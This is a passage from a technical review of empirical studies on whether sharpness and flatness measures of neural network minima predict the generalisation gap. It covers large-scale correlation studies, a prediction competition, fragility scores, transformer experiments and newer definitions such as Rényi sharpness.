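Changing only how a measure accounts for depth can therefore make a mediocre measure competitive. The mutual information test, which includes comparisons at fixed depth, separates the norm from sharpness more clearly. The norm scores 0.012, about half the score of the worst-case bound and less than a quarter of the score of 1/α′².

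### Why the spectral bound ranked networks backwards

The spectral bound is based on the product of the layers' stretching factors, and in theory a larger bound allows a larger generalisation gap. In the experiments, however, networks with larger bounds usually had smaller gaps, and this was true for all seven settings.

Depth is the clearest case. The deeper networks in the study generalised better, even though the product over layers can be far larger for them. If every layer contributed a factor of 2, the product would be 128 for the shallowest networks, which had 7 convolutional layers, and about 34 million for the deepest, which had 25.

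Depth is only part of the problem. Replacing the product with the depth times the geometric mean, as for the Frobenius norms, changed ψ for depth from −0.909 to 0.909. This raised Ψ from −0.482 to −0.223, but it stayed negative because ψ for the other six settings did not change.

For those settings, part of the reason may be that networks with smaller gaps had trained for longer. Networks with more dropout, for example, generalised better, and they usually took more updates to reach the required loss and ended up further from their starting weights. Distance from the starting weights has a ψ of −0.833 for dropout and a Ψ of −0.341 overall. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising, because some theories suggest that networks closer to their starting weights should generalise better. To check whether weight decay was responsible, they looked only at networks trained without it, and the correlation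 was still negative.

Measuring the spectral bound from the origin instead of the starting weights raised Ψ from −0.508 to −0.434. Dropping the constants from the formula made no difference. The bound may still be valid for all these networks, since an upper limit can rise while the generalisation gap beneath it shrinks, but it doesn't explain why one network generalises better than another.

The spectral bound is still very informative about the gap. It puts only 23% of pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would put 77% in the right order, more than 1/α′² does. The mutual information test ignores direction, so a measure that is usually wrong can still score well. With no settings held fixed, the spectral bound removes 22% of the uncertainty about which network in a pair has the larger gap, compared with 17% for 1/α′².

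Much of that information is about depth. With depth held fixed, the figure falls to 8% for the spectral bound, but only to 14% for 1/α′². On the full test, the spectral bound scores 3.6% and 1/α′² scores 5.4%.

### Measures of the training run

The number of updates needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a Ψ of −0.279, so networks that needed more updates tended to generalise better. The number of further updates needed to reach 0.01 was almost unrelated to the generalisation gap, with a Ψ of −0.016.

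Gradient noise predicted generalisation better when measured at the end of training (Ψ = 0.292) than after one epoch (Ψ = 0.098). At the end of training, ψ was positive for all seven settings. Jiang and colleagues interpret this gradient noise as another kind of flatness. The result is one of the less stable ones. When they repeated the experiments five times, the average Ψ was 0.221, and ψ for dropout fell from 0.119 to almost zero.

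The repeats gave nearly the same results for most other measures. The average Ψ for 1/α′² was 0.512, with a standard deviation of 0.006, so its lead does not depend on the random starting weights.

### Stopping earlier and changing the dataset

The lead depends on how long training lasts. Jiang and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10 networks whose training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct class, and 0.01 to about 99%. The table gives Ψ for both stopping points and for SVHN, the house-number dataset.

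| Measure | CIFAR-10, loss 0.01 | CIFAR-10, loss 0.1 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/α′² | 0.516 | 0.256 | 0.517 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.398 | 0.218 | 0.365 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.360 | 0.243 | 0.319 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.378 | 0.318 | 0.407 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.294 |
| Oracle with 2-point noise | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.343 |

When training stopped earlier, Ψ for 1/α′² fell by half, and path norm and the sum of Frobenius norms both scored higher. The oracle's score barely changed, so the generalisation gaps had not become harder to tell apart. The drop may have occurred because these networks were further from a minimum, which makes measures of sharpness harder to interpret. Whatever the cause, the main result applies to networks that have fitted their training data very closely.

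On SVHN, 1/α′² again had the highest Ψ, ahead even of an oracle with only 1 point of noise (0.501). Its tau of 0.568 was lower than those of the sum of Frobenius norms (0.593) and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input image (0.636). In every SVHN comparison between networks that differed only in depth, the deeper one had the smaller gap, so ranking the networks by depth alone gives a tau of 0.624, which is also higher than that of 1/α′².

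The more recent *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* also finds sharpness measures promising on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. When the test images are corrupted or perturbed, sharpness and input-gradient measures are among the best individual measures for choosing a network, but each measure's usefulness depends on the conditions.

### Limits and errors in the paper

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only seven settings and used fairly small networks that do not reflect those used in production. They studied only convolutional image classifiers, on two datasets. They expected that varying more settings would give a better understanding of causes.

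The paper also contains several slips that could mislead anyone who quotes from its tables:

- The number of networks for each value of a setting should be 3⁶ = 729, but the paper gives it as 718.
- The inverse margin has a Ψ of 0.121 in the main text and −0.121 in the appendix. The rule of thumb for batch size also changes sign, from 0.652 to −0.652. In both cases the main text's sign fits its discussion of the results.
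- Path norm has a Ψ of 0.311 in the main text and 0.280 in the appendix. The average over the five repeats is 0.298.
- The appendix lists a Ψ of 0.284 for the full magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound, but −0.126 for its average over five runs. The first figure closely matches a different variant in the repeats, so it is probably mislabelled.
- The main text credits 1/α′² with the highest mutual information score overall. In the appendix, the spectral bound measured from the starting weights is slightly higher, at 0.0559 against 0.0544.
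- The appendix gives the default stopping loss as 0.1, while the main text gives 0.01. The separate appendix table for a loss of 0.1 suggests that the main text is right.

None of these affects the top ranking of 1/α′² on Ψ. The mislabelled bound matters more, because it would make the full magnitude-aware bounds look better than they are.

### Consequences for the sharpness hypothesis

The study is good evidence for claim 2, that among networks that fit the training data equally well, sharper ones tend to generalise worse. It covers far more networks than earlier studies, and the relation holds on average for each of the seven settings. But the relation has many exceptions, and its strength depends on how sharpness is defined. Even among the four measures of tolerable change, Ψ ranges from 0.315 to 0.516.

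The results only partly support claim 4, that one sharpness measure can rank networks trained in many different ways. Even the best measure ranked about a quarter of all CIFAR-10 pairs in the wrong order, and a score that just followed the rules of thumb about the settings would have had a higher Ψ (0.59). It is also unclear how well 1/α′² would do under stricter scoring, because the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested did not include worst-case sharpness.

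The results provide little evidence about claim 1, that large batches lead to sharper minima. The tables relate sharpness to the generalisation gap, not directly to batch size. Smaller batches usually gave smaller gaps, and the sharpness measure 1/α′² usually rose with the gap when batch size varied, so sharpness probably rose with batch size. But the largest batch had only 128 examples, and the effect of going from 32 to 128 may not hold for batches of several thousand.

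The study does not settle whether sharpness causes the accuracy lost with large batches (claim 3), because it included no large-batch training and did not vary sharpness independently of the training settings. The mutual information score of 1/α′² does not settle this either, because that test holds at most two of the seven settings fixed.

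## Stricter and later comparisons of many measures

Because Ψ averages over all the changes, a measure can have a high Ψ and still be wrong every time about one particular change, such as going from four blocks of layers to five. In their 2020 study, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored each measure by its worst result instead.

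### Pairs of networks and the sign-error

Dziugaite and colleagues used a network design similar to that of the 2019 comparison and varied five settings:

- learning rate: five values from 0.001 to 0.01
- depth: 2 to 6 blocks of three convolutional layers
- width: five values from 200 to 400 channels
- number of training examples: 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000
- dataset: CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

This gives 1,000 combinations. They trained ten networks for each, with different random seeds, and discarded the 300 runs that did not reach a training loss of 0.01 and a training accuracy above 99%.

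An environment here is a pair of combinations that differ in only one setting. One environment, for example, compares networks of depth 3 and 4 that have the same width, learning rate and data. With ten networks on each side, it contains 100 pairs of networks. There are 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs of networks if each change is counted in both directions.

Let C and C′ be the values of a measure for the two networks in a pair, and G and G′ their generalisation gaps. The sign-error is the average over the pairs of

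½ · [1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)],

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pair adds 0 if the measure and the gap move in the same direction, and 1 if they move in opposite directions. Tossing a coin would give 0.5 on average. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. A measure that is always right in 99 environments and always wrong in one has an average sign-error of 0.01 but a robust sign-error of 1.

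### Removing differences within the noise

Each test set had 10,000 images, so a small difference in measured error could be due to the choice of images. If D is the difference in measured error between two networks, Dziugaite and colleagues kept the pair only if

(1 − 2e^(−10,000 · D²/2))² > 0.5,

which requires a difference of about 2 percentage points. They gave more weight to larger differences and dropped any environment with fewer than about 12 usable pairs.

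The filter is conservative and must have removed many real but small differences. At a test error of 20%, the sampling noise in the difference between two networks is typically about 0.6 points or less, so a 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The filter removed most of the comparisons of width, leaving only 328 of 4,000 environments, because all the networks already had far more weights than they needed and widening them barely changed the error. The 2019 study had no such filter, so its low scores for width may partly reflect noise. Filtering lowered the average sign-error for many measures but did not change the worst results.

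### Every measure failed somewhere

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures. Each was wrong about every pair in at least one environment, so each had a robust sign-error of 1.

How often the measures failed depended on which setting changed. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, partly because every formula divides by the number of examples. But the rest of the formula can grow with more data, and a few measures based on Frobenius norms rose, mostly for shallow, narrow networks. When the learning rate changed, norm measures did better than the others.

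The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of these environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, including 1/σ′, where σ′ is the amount of random noise, relative to each weight's size, that the network tolerates. This measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 blocks but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted considerably.

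On SVHN alone, every measure still had a robust sign-error of 1, but many had low sign-errors in at least 90% of the environments. Path norm had no sign-errors for depth. For the PAC-Bayes bound that uses the length of the weight vector, the researchers traced the depth failures to ten environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training examples.

The PAC-Bayes flatness measures were therefore among the more reliable, though none was reliable throughout. They also did relatively well, as did path norm, when Dziugaite and colleagues tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap instead of its direction.

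Six of the 24 measures involve flatness, and all six use random noise, so the result does not cover worst-case sharpness. The best measure in the 2019 comparison, 1/α′², is a worst-case measure and was not included, so we don't know whether it would have failed too.

### Differences from the 2019 study

Most networks in the 2019 study used dropout, while those in the 2020 study used neither dropout nor weight decay. Dziugaite and colleagues trained all the 2020 networks using SGD with momentum and did not vary the batch size, so their results are not direct evidence about the large-batch gap. They also pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which the 2019 study had analysed separately.

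These differences may explain why the studies' results on depth conflict. Several measures predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 study, but none did much better than chance in the 2020 study, even on average. In both studies, path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness measures did fairly well on average, and spectral measures did poorly.

### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

With thousands of environments, a measure can fail the test by being wrong in just one, so some failures could be due to chance. A measure unrelated to the setting would get all 100 pairs in an environment wrong only about once in 185,000 environments. But if the noise filter leaves 12 pairs, they may involve as few as seven networks, three with one value of the setting and four with the other. The chance of getting them all wrong is then about 1 in 35.

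Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect one theory to cover every case. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its predictions do not depend on the length of its weight vector, yet some valid bounds on its error do. These bounds can be informative because the training method produces a short vector when the margin is wide, but lengthening the vector after training makes them uninformative. A measure can therefore be useful for ordinary training even if it isn't a cause of good generalisation.

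The worst case is the right standard for a claim that a measure explains generalisation everywhere, since one systematic failure refutes that claim. It is too strict for claim 2, which describes only a tendency, and for someone who needs a measure that is usually right. How often a measure fails and what the failures have in common are more useful for those purposes, and the study reports both.

### The 2020 prediction competition

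A competition at NeurIPS 2020 tested generalisation measures on networks that the measures' designers had not seen. According to *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), the organisers asked for measures that were robust and general. Each entry had to rank trained networks by their generalisation gap.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that the competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, drawn from six image datasets. Each task contained networks trained on the same data with different settings. Contestants could develop their measures on four of the tasks, and the final ranking used the other four.

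Jiang and colleagues scored the entries on each task with a version of the 2019 study's mutual information test, which gives values from 0 to 1.

The winners, Natekar and Sharma, did not use sharpness. According to *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021), they combined two quantities:

- the network's accuracy on blends of training examples, each halfway between two originals
- the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class in the network's internal representation with the distance between classes.

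The first of these works like a makeshift test set. *Input margins can predict generalization too* notes that ranking these networks by their generalisation gap was essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, so a good estimate of accuracy was enough to do well. Later researchers found that accuracy on a synthetic test set also predicted generalisation very well, but this result does not identify any property of the network that makes it generalise.

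The organisers supplied a sharpness measure as a baseline. In a forum post, *explain the baseline behavior*, a contestant reported that this baseline scored about 0.104 on one public task and 0.005 on another. Two tasks are too few to judge sharpness, but the twentyfold difference suggests that its usefulness depends heavily on which networks are compared. The winning entry shows that good predictions do not require sharpness, but it does not establish whether sharpness affects generalisation.

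### Small training changes that move the measures

A good measure should have similar values for two networks with nearly the same test error. In their 2025 position paper, Zhang and Louis argue that many measures do not. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training that hardly affects test error can greatly change the measure's value or reverse its trend.

Path norm is one of their main examples. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with growing amounts of data. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, path norm fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it fell and then rose. With Adam at 0.001, it again fell as the training set grew, by about four orders of magnitude. Test error was similar in all three cases.

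The learning rate also affected how path norm responded to wrong labels. When Zhang and Louis trained with SGD and corrupted more of the labels, path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

After the network had stopped making training errors, the PAC-Bayes bounds and the length of the weight vector kept rising under Adam but barely changed under SGD.

The PAC-Bayes bound that uses the length of the weights was less sensitive to training settings than path norm, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn.

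### An instability score

To compare measures more systematically, Zhang and Louis trained three network designs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of the six combinations they used seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then took every pair of runs whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point and computed

|ln C − ln C′|.

The instability score is the median over these pairs. A score of 0.69 means the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with nearly equal test error. The table gives the median over the six combinations.

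| Measure | Instability score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Magnitude-aware flatness, 1/σ′ | 0.238 | 1.27 |
| Flatness, 1/σ | 0.419 | 1.52 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.516 | 1.68 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.650 | 1.92 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.92 |
| Distance from starting weights | 1.405 | 4.08 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

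The flatness measures are steadier than most of the norms. The magnitude-aware version, which scales the noise to each weight, was steadier than the unscaled version in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, all except DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. Worst-case sharpness is again missing from the comparison.

The scores are hard to compare across families of measures, because squaring a measure doubles its score without changing how it ranks networks. The 2019 study used 1/σ², which would score about 0.84 here. The spectral product's score is very large mainly because the measure multiplies a factor for every layer. Using the geometric mean instead lowers the score to 0.857, though both versions rank networks of the same design identically.

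A measure can also score low because it responds to very little. The number of weights, for example, is perfectly stable but does not explain why training settings matter. The magnitude-aware bound responds only weakly to flatness, as shown earlier. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

They recommend measures based on the function a network computes instead of its weights. Their example uses P, the probability that a network with random weights would label every training example correctly. With n training examples, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data satisfies

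−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1),

where δ and γ are the permitted chances of failure. With 10,000 examples, P = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a 5% chance for each kind of failure, the error is below about 9.7%. Harder data are less likely to be fitted by chance, which makes P smaller and the bound higher. In the experiments, the bound put the three datasets in the right order.

But P depends only on the network's design and the data. The bound is the same for batch sizes of 32 and 5,000, so it can't explain the large-batch gap. Zhang and Louis accept that the bound can't distinguish the effects of different optimisers.

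Requiring sharpness alone to stay constant whenever test error does may also be too strict. In a PAC-Bayes bound, a shorter weight vector can compensate for greater sharpness, so two networks could have the same error with different combinations of sharpness and weight length. Testing this requires examining sharpness together with another quantity.

### Sharpness and complexity together

The 2019 study combined sharpness with the length of the weight vector and found that the length added almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formula for combining them was the problem. Their 2026 study kept sharpness and complexity as separate numbers and tested a weaker prediction: a network that is both flatter and less complex than another should have a smaller generalisation gap. They made no prediction for a network that is flatter but more complex.

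The Pareto contradiction rate is

(pairs where the prediction is wrong) / (pairs where there is a prediction).

Random guessing would give 50%. They also fitted a linear formula,

gap = β₀ + β₁ · sharpness + β₂ · complexity,

and recorded R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains.

They combined four sharpness measures with four complexity measures, giving 16 pairs. The complexity measures were the length of the weight vector, path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a new one called the function norm. To compute it, they run the network on a fixed set of examples, subtract the average score from each example's class scores, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The function norm stays the same when the weights change but the network's outputs don't.

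For each of 12 combinations of dataset, design and optimiser, they trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight penalties and momentum values. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 networks per combination.

The table shows results for convolutional networks trained with SGD, the first four on CIFAR-10 and the last two on CIFAR-100. Sharpness here is the average rise in loss when each weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of half that weight's magnitude. Each cell gives the contradiction rate, then R².

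| Network | Sharpness alone | Function norm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.3%; 0.86 | 25.7%; 0.20 | 1.5%; 0.95 |
| VGG-13 | 21.2%; 0.82 | 24.1%; 0.30 | 2.8%; 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 19.1%; 0.53 | 16.2%; 0.72 | 1.5%; 0.85 |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation | 17.5%; 0.70 | 13.1%; 0.68 | 3.4%; 0.85 |
| Wide ResNet | 5.8%; 0.88 | 10.9%; 0.74 | 1.7%; 0.95 |
| Wide ResNet, no batch normalisation | 46.3%; 0.00 | 29.1%; 0.28 | 31.3%; 0.32 |

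In five of the six groups, the two quantities together explain most of the variation in the generalisation gap. Sharpness predicts the gap well only when the noise is large. For ResNet-18, the trace of the magnitude-aware Hessian, which measures curvature at the minimum itself, has a contradiction rate of 55.4% when used alone, slightly worse than guessing.

The low contradiction rates in the last column make complexity's contribution look larger than it is, because they exclude every pair on which the two measures disagree. If two measures each order 80% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of pairs, and only 6% of those are wrong. The same calculation on the table's figures gives a combined rate of about 5.0% for ResNet-18, compared with the actual 1.5%, and 0.7% for the Wide ResNet with batch normalisation, compared with the actual 1.7%.

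R² is better evidence because it uses all the networks. Adding the function norm raises R² from 0.53 to 0.85 for ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for the ordinary ResNet-18.

### What the function norm may be measuring

Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, whereas the earlier comparisons used error rates. The function norm grows with the size of a network's scores. Larger scores increase the loss on confident mistakes, so they can raise the test loss without changing the test error. Part of the function norm's success may therefore come from measuring overconfidence.

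Confidence could also explain why curvature at the minimum performs so poorly on its own. A more confident network has lower curvature, so it can look flatter while its test loss is higher. Comparing networks with similar function norms would partly correct for this. Repeating the analysis with test error would show how much of the result depends on confidence.

The function norm matters most when networks of different designs are compared. Cheng and colleagues pooled the 152 CIFAR-10 networks from the first four rows of the table. Within each row, sharpness alone had explained at least half of the variation in the gap, but in the pooled set it explained only 2%. The function norm alone explained 81%, and the two together explained 88%. Sharpness and the length of the weight vector together explained only 17%.

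When the comparison also included networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different weight penalty, sharpness and the function norm together explained only 32% of the variation. The contradiction rate was still low, at 6.6%, so the relation may hold without being linear.

These results support claim 2 among networks of the same design, except for the Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, where all 16 pairs of measures had contradiction rates of at least 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures or additional factors would explain this exception. The pooled results count against claim 4, because sharpness alone did not provide a common scale for comparing networks of different designs.

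## Tests on modern architectures and newer definitions

The comparisons of 2019 and 2020 used small convolutional networks trained from scratch on small images. Many current models are transformers, and users often fine-tune them: they take a network already trained on a much larger dataset and train it a little further on their own task. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts test error in such models.

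Their test was easier to pass than the 2019 one because they compared only networks with the same design and training set. They looked for a high correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least low test error among the flattest networks. The weaker result would mean that flatness is enough for good performance but not necessary.

### Four collections of transformers

Other research groups had already trained all the large networks in the study:

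- 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained from scratch on ImageNet. They differed in augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- Vision transformers first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. One was the base model, and the other 71 were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
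- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured magnitude-aware sharpness in the worst case and the average case, each with and without normalising the class scores to remove the effect of confidence. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error over three radii. A positive value means sharper networks tended to have higher test error.

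| Networks | Worst case, normalised | Worst case, not normalised | Average, normalised | Average, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Fine-tuned from CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
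| BERT on MNLI | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero or negative. The clear exception is normalised average-case sharpness on the networks trained from scratch, which ordered about 72% of pairs correctly. But the same measure correlated negatively on the networks fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k. Andriushchenko and colleagues also pooled those two collections and found that the networks with the larger pretraining set generalised much better but had higher worst-case sharpness.

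The ImageNet networks were not trained to zero training error, so they may have been some way from a minimum, and their worst-case sharpness may partly reflect the remaining gradient instead of the curvature. The study also used test error instead of the generalisation gap. This matters when training error varies, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar trend with the gap.

The MNLI result is limited evidence because all 50 copies of BERT had nearly the same test error, which left little variation to predict. They differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Accuracy on one part of it ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness did not predict these differences well either. Tau ranged from −0.58 to 0.24 and was usually negative.

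### When sharper networks did better

Sharper CLIP networks usually did better than flatter ones on data from a different source than the training data, although people often expect the reverse. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the networks on several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong). On ImageNet-A, average-case sharpness without normalisation had a tau of −0.67 at the smallest radius, so the sharper network made fewer errors in about five pairs out of six.

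The learning rate is a likely explanation. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate tends to produce a flatter network, but it also moves the weights further from those of the base model, CLIP. CLIP learned from a far larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet, and a network that stays close to CLIP keeps more of its robustness. A high learning rate therefore lowers sharpness and raises the error on unusual images.

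Sharpness may only reflect the learning rate. When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often lowers both sharpness and test error, so sharpness looks like a good predictor. In another setting, a high learning rate does harm.

Andriushchenko and colleagues think this may also explain some of the earlier positive results. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and (in networks with normalisation) weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all four may therefore mostly test the effect of noise rather than provide four independent tests of sharpness.

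### A controlled test on small networks

The results on large models could differ from earlier ones because of the transformer design, the larger datasets or the higher training loss. To separate these, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, the augmentation and the use of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. They computed 12 kinds of sharpness at four radii each.

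Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, worst-case sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, tau was at most 0.30 for any kind of sharpness and fell as low as −0.53.

Pooling networks trained with and without mixup can reverse the correlation between sharpness and test error. Suppose two networks trained with mixup have sharpness 10 and 20 and test errors of 4% and 5%, while two trained without it have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 6% and 7%. The sharper network has the higher error within each group but the lower error in all four pairs that mix the groups, so tau over the six pairs is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. Mixup could plausibly produce this pattern because it makes networks less confident, which raises the curvature of the cross-entropy loss.

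For the vision transformers, all 48 correlations with test error were negative, from −0.04 to −0.68. These networks were small and had fitted their training data, so neither the size of ImageNet nor a high training loss can explain the result.

The study does not directly contradict the 2019 comparison. The best measure there, 1/α′², fixed the amount of damage to the network's performance, not the size of the change to its weights. The 2019 networks were also trained without data augmentation or mixup, and all stopped at about the same training loss. The ResNet results suggest that these restrictions mattered, because sharpness can predict generalisation well within a narrow family of training recipes and fail when the recipes vary more.

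### Why one definition may not suit all data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to show what sharpness measures. Its prediction for an input x is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ,

and training adjusts the weights uᵢ and vᵢ. With suitably scaled weight changes and uncorrelated inputs, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|.

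A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than one with coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2. The second solution is flatter in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 0.5 rather than 1. The sum is a better guide to generalisation if the true rule depends on only a few inputs, and the largest coefficient is better if the rule depends on many inputs about equally.

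They trained 200 such models with 200 inputs, 90% of which were irrelevant. The appropriate average-case measure had a tau of about 0.8 with test loss, while the worst-case measure could show the opposite trend. Choosing the appropriate measure required knowing that the true rule was sparse, and nobody knows anything comparable about ImageNet.

Several later papers argue that sharpness does matter but that earlier studies measured the wrong kind. Some of their proposals are for particular architectures, such as the exact formula for certain convolutional networks in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). The three proposals below are meant for transformers or for networks in general.

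### Symmetries in attention layers

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that existing measures fail on transformers because attention layers allow many more changes of weights that leave the network's outputs the same. Attention compares every position in the input with every other. If the rows of a matrix Z represent the positions, the comparison scores are

Z · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · Zᵀ,

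where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. Only their product matters. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel.

Magnitude-aware sharpness corrects for this only when A is diagonal, so that it scales each coordinate separately. In the vision transformers trained on ImageNet, A is a 64 × 64 matrix for each attention unit, and only 64 of its 4,096 adjustable entries are on the diagonal. The other entries allow A to be a rotation, which can change magnitude-aware sharpness, as an earlier example showed.

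Da Silva and colleagues therefore define sharpness on a quotient manifold, a space in which all the weight settings connected by a symmetry count as one point. In the two-weight network with output w₁w₂x, all pairs of weights with the same product would count as one point, so the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would have the same sharpness.

This removes a real defect, but it probably can't explain all the failures that Andriushchenko and colleagues found. Their ResNets have no attention layers, yet the pooled correlations for those networks were also weak. The copies of BERT all started fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, so they had less opportunity to reach very different but equivalent settings.

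### How unevenly the curvature is spread

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. The largest eigenvalue ignores all the others, and the trace does not distinguish one very steep direction from many moderately steep ones. For a single layer of the network, they take the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian and divide each by their sum to get proportions pᵢ. Rényi sharpness is

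−(1/(1 − α)) · ln Σ pᵢ^α.

This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of proportions is spread. The order α is a positive number other than 1, and a higher order gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

Minima A and B from the section on definitions show the effect of α. A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, and B has 100 eigenvalues of 10. With α = 2, Rényi sharpness is −1.4 at A and −4.6 at B, so A is sharper. With α = 0.5, the values are −4.1 and −4.6, so the difference is much smaller.

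Rényi sharpness divides the eigenvalues by their sum, so multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The division is meant to make the measure unaffected by rescaling whole layers. But it also means that a layer with a curvature of 0.001 in every direction has the same Rényi sharpness as one with a curvature of 1,000 in every direction. Rényi sharpness therefore does not measure how much the loss rises when the weights change, which was the original idea of sharpness.

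Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on networks they trained with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight penalties and optimisers. The table gives Kendall's tau with the generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss. The last column is for magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness.

| Network | Data | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Trace | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
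| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.11 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 | 0.26 |

These correlations are much higher than those of the older measures, and they hold for almost every layer. However, Zhang and colleagues tried about 30 values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They gave the worst-case measures a similar advantage by choosing the best of 13 radii. Chance alone can't explain the results, because with about 30 networks per CIFAR task, tau for an unrelated measure would typically be within about 0.13 of zero. Zhang and colleagues also report that α = 0.5 and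 α = 1.5 work consistently well. But as long as α is chosen using test results, the measure can't be computed without held-out data.

A bigger concern is that the networks trained for a fixed number of epochs rather than to the same training loss. Jiang and colleagues found that differences in training loss can predict the generalisation gap very well, so Rényi sharpness may partly reflect how closely each network fitted its data. Confidence could also matter, because an overconfident network has low curvature and a high test loss, which would explain why the trace has such negative correlations here. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum removes the effect of confidence on the overall level of curvature, but confidence may still affect how the curvature is spread across them.

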